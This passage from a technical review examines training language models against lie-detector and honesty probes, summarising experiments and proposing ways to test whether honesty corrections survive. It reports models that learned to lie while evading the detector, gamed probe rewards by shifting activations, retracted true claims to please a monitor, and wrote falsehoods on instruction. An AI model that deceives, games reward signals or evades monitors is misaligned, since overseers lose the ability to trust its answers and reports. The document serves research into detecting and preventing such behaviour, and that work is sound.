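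Duan also repaired frozen probes without any labels. The method runs the same prompts through both models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. It repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the standard was lenient, since recovering half the lost AUC counted as a repair. For the two most fragile properties, the AUC returned almost to its original level.

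Mapping the student's activations back to those of the base model suits properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, because training doesn't change them. It is riskier for honesty, which is a property of the model's own behaviour. If the student has become more honest, the mapping could remove signs of that improvement along with the drift.

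## Does the model become honest, or learn to satisfy the signal?

Both outcomes have occurred. In one experiment, a lie detector helped to label the training data, and one of the trained models then lied in more than 90% of its answers, almost always undetected. In another, a model trained with rewards from probes learned to correct or withdraw many of its own false claims. A model games the signal when it scores well on the detector used in training without becoming more honest. Whether this happens seems to depend mainly on whether an undetected lie earns more reward than the truth, and on how widely the training searches for such lies.

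### How the pressure on a signal grows

Filtering a fixed set of answers puts the least optimization pressure on a probe. If the filter keeps half the answers, no answer can become more than twice as likely, and a falsehood that the probe fails to detect can pass the filter only if it was already in the set.

Preference pairs apply stronger pressure, because DPO keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. But if the pairs are fixed, the model gets no feedback on its own new answers.

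Reinforcement learning removes that limit, because the model writes a new batch of answers after each update. A rare answer that scores well can therefore become common. With a KL penalty of strength β, the model that this process would eventually reach gives answer y a probability

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability and R(y) is the reward. Suppose the starting model gives a certain false answer once in 10,000 samples, and that answer earns 1 more than any other. Choosing the best of 32 samples would return it at most 0.32% of the time. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 would multiply its odds by about 22,000 and raise its probability to 69%.

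A developer can also include the probe's score directly in the loss and backpropagate through the probe. The model can then improve its score by moving its activations across the probe's boundary, without changing what it writes. If the probe is instead applied to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text, the model being trained can improve its score only by writing different text.

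### Early uses of probe penalties

The first of these experiments applied very little pressure. Reward models often favour answers that agree with the user, so Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations to give each answer a sycophancy score S. They then replaced the reward R with

R − λS,

setting λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward did.

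A language model commented on 300 poems after the user claimed to like or dislike them, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments. Choosing from more comments made the result more sycophantic with the original reward, but less sycophantic with the penalty. The researchers didn't train the model that wrote the comments, so it couldn't adapt to the probe.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe to train a one-billion-parameter Gemma model in two experiments. In the first, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the probe picked the least and most toxic as a DPO pair. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when an ordinary text classifier picked the pairs. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's output to the loss as a penalty. Toxicity rose to 35%, only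 slightly below the 38% without the penalty.

Using the probe to pick pairs didn't hide toxicity from later probes. A refitted probe had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.77 when the text classifier had picked the pairs. The penalty in the loss lowered the training probe's AUC from 0.97 to 0.94, but a refitted probe recovered the difference. Each figure comes from a single training run. With 100 test prompts, the gap between 11% and 14% is three responses.

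### A lie detector in the labelling process

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on honesty. Its dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an internal log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the background information. The model is always given this information, so ignorance can't explain a false answer.

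They imagine two groups of labellers. Cheap labellers prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it, and expensive ones always recognise a lie. A lie detector decides which answers the expensive labellers review. The procedure is:

1. Train the detector on 5% of the examples. It is a linear probe that reads the activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the middle layer, at the end of the answer.
2. Run the detector on the remaining pairs. An undetected lie gets a reward of 2, a truthful answer gets 1, and a detected lie gets −1.
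3. Convert the rewards into preferences. The lie becomes the chosen answer with probability exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)).
4. Fine-tune Llama on the chosen answers, then train it further with either DPO or GRPO. For GRPO, a separate reward model learns to predict the preferences and scores new answers.
5. Have GPT-4o judge whether the trained model's answers are deceptive.

The detector always reads the original model's activations, and it is used only for labelling.

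With these rewards, an undetected lie is preferred to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for detected lies, which would fit a reward gap of 3 rather than the stated 2.

GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. Above that range, the lying rate fell sharply. With DPO, the lying rate changed gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The table shows the three models examined most closely, along with the original model.

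| Model | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied 22% of the time, which makes the DPO result less impressive. A rate just under 25% would mean that training hadn't made the model more honest, only that it hadn't taught it to lie much more. Some of the original model's lies came from prompts stating that outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie. GPT-4o's verdicts matched human labels only 91% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

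### Why the model must have selected its lies

Suppose a model lies without regard to the detector, which catches a share p of lies. Its average reward is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

Telling the truth earns 1, so lying without regard to whether the detector will catch it earns less than honesty whenever p is above one third. At p = 0.7, lying this way earns −0.1 on average. The GRPO models trained with such detectors still lied most of the time, so their lies can't have been a typical sample. Training must have favoured lies that the detector was likely to miss, and the trained models did evade the detector they had been trained with almost every time.

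An average detection rate can hide large differences between lies. Suppose 80% of lies are of a kind that the detector catches 85% of the time, and the other 20% are of a kind that it catches only 10% of the time. The overall rate is 70%, but the two kinds earn very different rewards:

| Answer | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common kind of lie | 85% | −0.55 |
| Rare kind of lie | 10% | 1.7 |
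| Truth | – | 1 |

GRPO sampled eight answers to each question, so it could find the rare lies that passed the detector and make them common. DPO trained on one fixed pair per question, so it had little chance to learn which lies pass. It mostly learned the overall preference in the data, where the truthful answer is preferred in about 70% of pairs at this detection rate.

In general, a kind of lie earns more reward than the truth once it passes more than two thirds of the time. This may explain why the GRPO models switched so abruptly. Training favours the truth until the model can find a kind of lie that passes that often, and then shifts the model towards that lie.

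The GRPO models had to find these lies through the reward model, which imperfectly copied the labelling process. When the detector misses only 5% of lies, the reward model gets few examples of lies that pass. Cundy and Gleave also tried a stronger reward model that learned from the actual rewards instead of the noisy preferences. By their estimate, this raised the detection rate needed for honesty from about 60% to about 75%, so a better reward model can make honesty harder to achieve. (The 60% figure is lower than the 70% to 75% they give elsewhere for the ordinary reward model.) They expect larger models to learn to evade detection from fewer examples, although their tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

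### An excellent detector can still be too weak

The detector had an AUC of 0.993, but its detection rate depended on the threshold. Every false alarm triggers an expensive review, so a developer has a reason to set the threshold high. When the detector falsely flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, it caught about 68% of lies, which is in the dangerous range. At a 1% false-alarm rate it caught about 91%, and catching more than 99% required a false-alarm rate above 10%.

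Despite this risk, the method is attractive because random checks waste reviews when lies are rare. In one calculation by Cundy and Gleave, 10% of answers are lies and the developer can review about 15% of all answers. If the reviews are random, a lie still receives an average reward of about 1.5, more than the truth does. If a detector that catches 80% of lies chooses which answers to review, the average reward for a lie that doesn't try to evade the detector falls to −0.4.

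A cheaper variant removes the reviewers and treats every alarm as correct, so a truthful answer that triggers the detector also gets −1. This saves 48,600 reviews in a typical set-up. In preliminary tests, its results were similar to the original method's up to a detection rate of about 90%. Above that rate, deception rose again as false alarms became common, though a single run accounted for part of the rise. With a false-alarm rate of q, the average reward for a truthful answer is only 1 − 2q.

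A developer who uses a truthfulness probe's output directly as the reward is in this position, but usually has a much worse probe, such as those in the ITI experiments.

### What the KL penalty protects

When the detector caught about 68% of lies, increasing the KL penalty's weight, β, reduced deception in the GRPO models towards zero. Below β = 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at β = 0.001 they all followed the same template. The penalty had much less effect when the detector caught about 91% of lies, and it made no clear difference to DPO.

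The formula for π* shows how a modest change in β can decide the outcome. Suppose the starting model tells the truth 80% of the time and a lie that passes 0.1% of the time, and the rest of its lies get caught. With rewards of 1, 2 and −1, the fully trained model would lie 16% of the time at β = 0.2 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1. (The real thresholds would differ, because a learned reward model has its own scale.)

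The penalty favours honesty here only because the starting model was mostly honest. If a student has already absorbed an honesty correction, a strong penalty would help preserve it during later training. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models tend to use ever smaller values of β.

Some of the detector's signal remained after the model learned to game it. Nearly all answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those answers but also raised more false alarms.

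### Rewards from a model's own features

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had more success with probes as rewards. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and they trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to deal with its own hallucinations. To build the probes, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers using web search. It labelled 23% of the claims as unsupported. Training then works as follows:

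1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question, for example about a person, a medical topic or a legal case.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the answer. One probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and another estimates how likely the claim is to be a hallucination.
3. If that estimate is at least 0.7, the model receives the claim in a separate prompt and has to keep, correct or retract it. It writes 32 responses.
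4. The frozen copy reads the responses. One reward probe grades corrections and another grades retractions. The frozen copy also checks in words that each response is readable and specific, and a response that fails earns nothing or a small penalty.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the better responses more likely.

The main result, a 58% fall in hallucinations, requires keeping the first two probes on after training and using the reward probes to select among 32 responses to each flagged claim. The detailed results, averaged over three runs, show where the fall comes from.

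| Set-up | Unsupported claims per answer | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, with successful corrections deducted | 7.4 | 58% |

The trained model alone accounts for 10 points. Another 35 come from placing corrections in the answer, which makes the model more careful in the text that follows. The last 13 come from the corrections themselves, after subtracting the harm they do to true claims.

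With the probes switched off, the model keeps 10 of the 58 points, or about 17%. Training rewarded the responses to flagged claims rather than the first draft, so the 10 points are a side effect, not the result of trying to train in the whole correction. Rewarding accurate first drafts might achieve more. Training also doesn't account for all 58 points, because the original model's hallucinations already fell by about 31% when it used the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections.

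The side effect looks like a real improvement. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it wasn't avoiding errors by saying less. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better 50.9% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Gemma on the examples used to build the reward probes, its first drafts did not improve.

Asking Gemma to grade itself in words was a poor substitute for the probes. When each method chose from 256 responses by the original model, the probes' choices resolved 34% of the flagged hallucinations and Gemma's resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own grades made it hallucinate more. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

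### What the model learned besides honesty

The trained model also learned to accept the monitor's flags, even when they were wrong. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model kept the claim 29% to 43% of the time if it wrote a single response. The trained model almost never did, because a response that keeps a flagged claim gets no reward even if the claim is true. These wrong flags occurred about once per answer. The 58% figure already accounts for the damage, but the model has learned to satisfy the signal in these cases, since it withdraws true claims when challenged.

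The monitoring caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. In about 3% of answers, an early mistaken correction derailed everything after it.

Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results, so a falsehood that Gemini marks as true would look like a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern but can't remove it.

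The reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. Using them to choose among 32 responses gave almost the same result whichever model's activations they read:

| Activations read by the reward probes | Corrected | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Trained model | 22.9% | 32.4% |

This is good news for a developer who wants to keep using the probes without running a second model. But the frozen copy computed every reward during training, so the trained model gained nothing by changing its own activations. The probes still worked after ordinary drift, but they weren't tested on a model trained under pressure to evade them. The result also concerns only how the probes rank responses, so a fixed threshold might still misclassify some.

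*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes another system that freezes the source of the reward. Several models answer from retrieved documents, and a critic scores their attention-head features. The critic stays frozen so that the reward doesn't change as the models learn.

### Why the results differ

The main difference is probably the incentive to lie. In DolusChat, an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth, whereas in the Goodfire experiment, a false correction that fooled the probe earned no more than a true one. A model that didn't know the right answer could still invent a plausible correction, but retracting the claim was easier. Before training, 69% of Gemma's graded retractions were adequate, compared with only 15% of its corrections. Retractions were also rewarded reasonably well, earning up to 0.65, compared with up to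 0.95 for corrections.

Detector accuracy mattered a great deal within Cundy and Gleave's experiment, but it doesn't explain the difference between that experiment and Goodfire's. Cundy and Gleave's detector had an AUC of 0.993, higher than the 0.94 of Goodfire's hallucination probe, although the tasks differed.

The amount of optimisation doesn't explain it either, at least not by simple measures. Goodfire trained on about 11.8 million responses, against 150,000 for the GRPO models in the lying experiment, and used a weaker KL penalty (0.02 instead of 0.1). Its learning rate was five times lower, so the comparison is rough. Where lying was rewarded, more optimisation clearly made the results worse, as shown by the differences between DPO and GRPO and between values of β.

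Prasad and colleagues suggest that, in their case, learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probes. They add that further training might change this.

### Training through a probe that keeps up

Putting a probe into the loss should be the easiest set-up to game, because the model can change its activations directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests a way to prevent this. The model writes answers to prompts, and for a single linear probe the training loss is

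L = average over answer tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL,

where z is the probe's score, positive for dishonesty. The first term disappears once a token scores −1 or lower. The KL term applies only to ordinary requests.

After every update to the model, the probe is trained for a few steps on a fixed set of answers already labelled honest or dishonest, using the current model's activations. If the model's training shifts all its activations towards the honest side, the activations for the labelled dishonest answers shift too, and retraining the probe moves its boundary in the same direction, whereas a frozen probe would classify the shifted activations as honest.

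The results fit this explanation. In tests on harmful requests, training against frozen probes moved the models' activations across the boundary, but the models kept complying. With updated probes, harmful answers fell substantially. For honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on prompts that instruct a model to deceive. Its score on MASK rose, and it largely kept its general abilities. In one example, a user demanded an article that used real evidence to prove *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model wrote it, while the trained model objected that the dinosaur was real.

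A new probe on the trained model could separate honest from dishonest answers about as well as a probe on the original model. But the honesty test used only 100 MASK prompts, and the researchers selected the version of the model with the best MASK score, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is.

Updating the probe doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model trained against harmfulness probes treated "bomb" as meaning a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, but it isn't what a developer who wanted an honest refusal was training for.

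### The argument about training against a monitor

Many safety researchers object to any training on a model's internals, which critics call "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (Benson, 2026) summarises their objection as the claim that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. If a developer penalises bad thoughts that a detector finds, the model may go on having them in a form that the detector misses, leaving the developer unable to notice them. Models can learn to evade monitors of their activations when rewarded for it.

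In Cundy and Gleave's worst model, 93% of answers were lies and nearly all of those lies passed the detector, so a pass was no evidence of honesty. Before training, the same detector at the same threshold had caught 57% of lies and flagged very few truthful answers. It would have been safer to use the detector only for testing, not for training.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, takes seriously the value of keeping a test out of training but argues against banning research on training with internals. All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. Developers already train on outputs, which a model can also learn to fake, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently. Internals might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being observed.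 Nanda doesn't yet trust any existing lie detector, so it also isn't settled that interpretability makes a good test.

Nanda argues that training tends to find the easiest way to score well. If the only way to score well is to evade the probe, the probe has to withstand every method of evasion the model can find. If honest behaviour also scores well, the probe only has to be harder to evade than honesty is to learn. Training on DolusChat with a weak detector is close to the first case, and Goodfire's corrections are close to the second.

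Work on updated probes found that regularly retraining the probe made the method more effective, and that new probes still worked afterwards. Nanda had expected the method to become more effective, but worried that retraining might produce a model that no probe can read. He thought a new probe would probably still work after training against a frozen one. One honesty experiment can't settle the matter, particularly because a probe can classify labelled examples well and still miss a new kind of lie.

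In the comments on Nanda's post, one participant guessed that reinforcement learning would do more damage than training through a probe, because a model that learns to avoid one detector by trial and error may avoid others too. According to another comment, an ordinary reward model is close to a probe on a model's last layer, and years of training with reward models don't seem to have ruined interpretability.

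A developer who trains on a probe can keep other probes out of training and use them for monitoring, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. Fitting the monitoring probes on different examples helps make them less alike. When Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes on separate samples of 500, the average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was only 0.25. But they fitted all ten on the same kind of comments, with labels from the same classifier, so a mistake in those labels could cause errors in every probe.

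## How can one test whether a correction has survived?

In most cases, a developer can tell whether a correction has survived by comparing four versions of a model on the same questions, alongside three control students. The tests have to cover both the models' answers and their internal signals.

### Four conditions and three controls

The four conditions are:

- the base model,
- the base model with the correction,
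- the student,
- the student with the correction applied again.

Comparing the student with the base model, both with and without the correction, shows how much of the correction's effect the student retained. Applying the same steering vector to the student then shows whether the vector still works. Suppose the corrected base model scores 60% and the student scores 55%. If steering raises the student to 60%, training absorbed most of the effect and steering supplies the rest. If the student stays at 55%, the vector may have stopped working. If its score falls, the correction is probably overshooting.

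The control students start from the same weights as the main student and get the same amount of training. Each tests a different explanation for the main student's improvement.

| What the control student learns from | Explanation it rules out if it improves less |
|---|---|
| The base model's ordinary outputs | Any training on these questions would have helped as much |
| Outputs steered in a random direction | Any disturbance of the teacher would have helped as much |
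| Unsteered outputs filtered for truth | True examples would have helped as much without steering |

The control trained on ordinary outputs matters because Casademunt and colleagues made censored models more honest just by fine-tuning them on ordinary chat. If the base model scores 40%, the corrected model 60% and the student 55%, the student keeps 15 of the correction's 20 points, a retention of 0.75. But if this control scores 44%, training alone accounts for 4 of those 15 points, and retention falls to 11 of 20, or 0.55.

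For a fair control, the developer should scale a random vector until it changes the teacher's token probabilities as much as the honesty vector does, measured by KL divergence. A random vector of the same length as the honesty vector would be too weak. In ITI, steering in random directions barely changed the model's score, so a teacher steered that way might write almost the same text as an unsteered one. The developer should also try several random directions, in case one happens to affect honesty.

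For the filtered control, the developer samples the base model repeatedly and keeps the true answers. The questions and the share of true answers should match those in the steered training set. Otherwise the filtered set will consist mostly of questions that the base model already answers well. If this control does as well as the main student, the steering vector was unnecessary.

The developer also needs separate sets of questions for finding the direction, training the student, choosing settings and running the final test. Using the final test to choose the best checkpoint would inflate the student's score.

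### What to measure

A test should score truth and informativeness separately. It should also count abstentions separately for questions the base model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong, because a single score can hide a change in caution. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test that awards 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The model's net score was 0.57, about the same as its predecessor's, but it abstained less and gave more right and more wrong answers.

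Calibration measures whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) sorts answers into ten confidence bins and computes a root-mean-square error, which can be written as

error = √( Σ (share of answers in bin) × (average confidence − accuracy)² ).

If half of a student's answers have 95% confidence and 75% accuracy, and the other half have 55% for both, the calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.2²), or about 0.14. A student that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of zero, although users can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust. The developer should therefore also check whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

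The test questions should include subjects absent from training, prompts that give the model a motive to lie, and requests for long answers. Evaluators should score each claim in the long answers and count the total, because the student model can make fewer errors by writing less.

Four more measurements concern the internal signals: the frozen probe, a refitted probe, a second probe never used in training, and a causal test of the old direction. The probes should read the same labelled statements in every model, so that differences in the text can't cause differences in their readings.

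The causal test adds and subtracts the old vector at several strengths, in both the base model and the student, and repeats this with random vectors. Subtraction matters because a student that already answers well has little room to improve. If subtracting the vector makes the base model less truthful but leaves the student unchanged even at high strengths, the direction probably no longer controls the student's answers.

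### Two invented results

Both examples use invented numbers. In the first, a developer distils a steering vector without using any probe in training.

| Invented numbers | Base | Corrected | Student | Control trained on ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 40% | 60% | 58% | 42% |
| Frozen probe, AUC | 0.90 | – | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Refitted probe, AUC | – | – | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Second probe, also frozen, AUC | 0.88 | – | 0.62 | 0.64 |
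| True answers after subtracting the old vector | 25% | – | 57% | 38% |

Retention is 0.9 and the control gained only 2 points, so most of the improvement comes from the correction. The frozen probe performs close to chance but the refitted one works, so the information survived in another direction. The frozen probe performs almost as badly on the control, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning broke it, regardless of what the outputs contained.

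Subtracting the old vector lowers the base model's score by 15 points and the student's by only 1. The developer can keep this student, but has to refit the monitoring probe and compute a new vector before steering again. None of this suggests that the student is less honest than its answers indicate.

In the second example, the developer rewards a student for scoring well on a probe that reads the student's own activations.

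| Invented numbers | Base | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers that the training probe rates honest | 34% | 88% |
| Those answers, with the probe reading the base model's activations | 34% | 35% |
| Own answers that a second probe rates honest | 33% | 36% |
| True answers | 40% | 41% |
| Labelled falsehoods that the training probe rates honest | 10% | 80% |
| Training probe on labelled statements, AUC | 0.90 | 0.88 |

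The probe's ratings rose by 54 points but the share of true answers rose by only 1, so the student is gaming the probe. In the second row, the base model reads the student's answers and the probe rates few of them honest, so the change must be in the student's activations, not its text. Those activations have moved towards the honest side even for falsehoods that someone else wrote. The AUC has hardly changed, so a higher threshold would make the probe useful again, at least until further training.

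If the second row had risen to 85%, the student would have learned to write falsehoods that the probe misses. The developer would have to collect and label examples of those falsehoods and train a better probe, because a new threshold wouldn't fix the problem.

### Why TruthfulQA isn't enough

Many studies of honesty corrections rely on TruthfulQA, but a model can score well on it for reasons unrelated to truth. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that many reference answers in the original multiple-choice version were paraphrases of one another, so a model that saw all the options could pick the odd one out. The replacement version offers one true and one false answer.

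The wording of answers in the new version still gives clues to whether they are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, including its length, its hedging and its number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful clue. The project's website reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This difference is partly to be expected, because the questions concern misconceptions and the right response is often "No".

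These clues can also mislead truth probes. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on several models' internal representations of TruthfulQA answers, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer was longer, hedged and negated, and the true one was a plain assertion. The Llama-3.2-3B classifier picked the true answer in only 26.7% of the new pairs, compared with 63.4% of naturally worded pairs. Training it on a cleaned set of 476 TruthfulQA pairs raised its accuracy on the new pairs to 45.0%, still below chance. Cleaning made little difference for some other models.

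A truth direction found with TruthfulQA may therefore partly be a direction for denying things, and a student model could improve its score by starting more answers with "No". Adding questions whose surprising answer is "yes" would help reveal this.

Models may also have seen the test before. *BenchMarker* (2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA online. Switching to another benchmark doesn't necessarily help, because some have worse flaws. In HaluEval QA, Namjoo and colleagues found that hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words, while accurate ones averaged 2.3.

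### Separating honesty from accuracy

Even a flawless truthfulness test can't tell a mistaken model from a lying one. MASK is designed to separate the two. Ren and colleagues built about 1,500 examples, 500 of them kept private to detect overfitting. A typical example works as follows:

1. Choose a checkable proposition, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%."
2. Give the model a prompt with a reason to misstate it, for instance a request to write misleading publicity.
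3. In separate conversations, ask the model about the proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions to check that its answers are consistent.
4. Have a judge model identify which version of the proposition each response commits to, then compare them.

Accuracy measures whether the answer a model gives without pressure matches the facts, and honesty measures whether what it says under pressure matches that answer. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

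If only accuracy rises, the distilled student's unpressured answers have improved, whereas a rise in honesty alone means that it contradicts those answers less often under pressure. If honesty rises while accuracy falls, the student may have started giving the falsehood both with and without pressure, which MASK doesn't count as lying.

The standard honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so it also rises when a model evades the question or has no consistent belief. According to Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, such cases make up about 25% to 35% of responses. Suppose a model lies on 40 of 100 examples, and training makes its beliefs inconsistent on 20 of those. Its honesty score rises from 60% to 80%, even though it makes no more honest statements than before. Ren and colleagues got similar overall results when they excluded examples with no belief, but a developer comparing a student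 with its base model should still report honest statements, lies, evasions and missing beliefs separately.

Ren and colleagues also used MASK to test a correction trained into the weights. Training adapters towards honesty vectors, with the method from *Representation Engineering*, raised the honesty score by 6.6 points on Llama-2-7B and 13.1 on Llama-2-13B. An honesty prompt raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. They didn't test steering at inference time with the same vectors, so these results can't show how much of its effect the trained adapters retained.

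A newer model isn't necessarily more honest under pressure. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a lower MASK score for Claude Mythos 5.1 than for its other models since Claude Mythos Preview. The model more often followed system prompts to write falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning described the claims as false but "low-harm".

Whether a false answer counts as lying or role-play depends on the grading rule. On a modified MASK, xAI reported dishonesty rates of 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses another version, which doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, and reports 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. The models also differ, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the drop reflects greater honesty. A retention experiment therefore needs the same grading rule in all conditions.

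### When judge errors matter

The judge is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports 90% to 96% accuracy for its automated judge on models outside the judge's training data. For MASK, Ren and colleagues found that the automated verdicts matched those based on human labels in 86.4% of 150 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 81% and 92%.

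Such errors needn't distort retention if they are equally common in every condition. Suppose a judge misclassifies 10% of true answers and 10% of false ones. Real scores of 40%, 60% and 55% for the base model, corrected model and student then appear as 42%, 58% and 54%. Retention is still 0.75, because the corrected model's and the student's gains over the base model both shrink by a fifth.

But if the student has learned an authoritative style, the judge might accept 20% of its false answers instead of 10%. The student would then appear to score 58.5%, and retention would rise to 1.03. To detect this, people should label a random sample of answers from each condition without knowing which model wrote them.

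### How uncertain is a retention figure?

A retention figure depends on which questions happen to be in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to analyse uncertainty in evaluations and in comparisons between models, and the same reasoning applies to retention.

Take an invented test of 500 questions on which the base model gets 200 right, the corrected model 300 and the student 275. Retention, R, is 0.75. For each question, count a change from wrong to right as +1, from right to wrong as −1, and no change as 0. Then compute

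e = (student's change) − R × (corrected model's change).

| Change from the base model | Questions | e |
|---|---|---|
| Both improve | 90 | 0.25 |
| Only the corrected model improves | 35 | −0.75 |
| Only the student improves | 10 | 1 |
| Both get worse | 15 | −0.25 |
| Only the corrected model gets worse | 10 | 0.75 |
| Only the student gets worse | 10 | −1 |
| Neither changes | 330 | 0 |

The average of e² is 0.104. The standard error of retention is approximately

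√(0.104 / 500) / 0.20 = 0.072,

where 0.20 is the corrected model's improvement. The 95% confidence interval is 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.072, or about 0.61 to 0.89.

With the same pattern on only 100 questions, the interval would run from 0.43 to 1.07, so the developer couldn't tell whether the student had kept less than half of the correction or all of it. Using different questions for each model would also widen the interval, to about ±0.28 with 500 questions per model. If the correction had added only 4 points, with the same variation in e, the margin would be about ±0.7. The approximation becomes unreliable when the improvement is that small, so resampling the questions many times and recalculating retention each time would be better.

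This interval covers only variation from the choice of questions. Retraining the student with a different random seed or sampling new answers from the same student could also change the result. Published error bars don't always cover every source of variation. The top score on the Scale Labs leaderboard is 96.28 ± 0.41, but a single run on 500 questions would have a margin of about ±1.7 from the choice of questions alone. The narrower interval probably describes variation between repeated runs.

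A developer should therefore train several students and several copies of each control, with new teacher outputs and a new seed each time. Resampling both the questions and the trained models then gives a confidence interval for the method, rather than for one student that may have scored well by chance.
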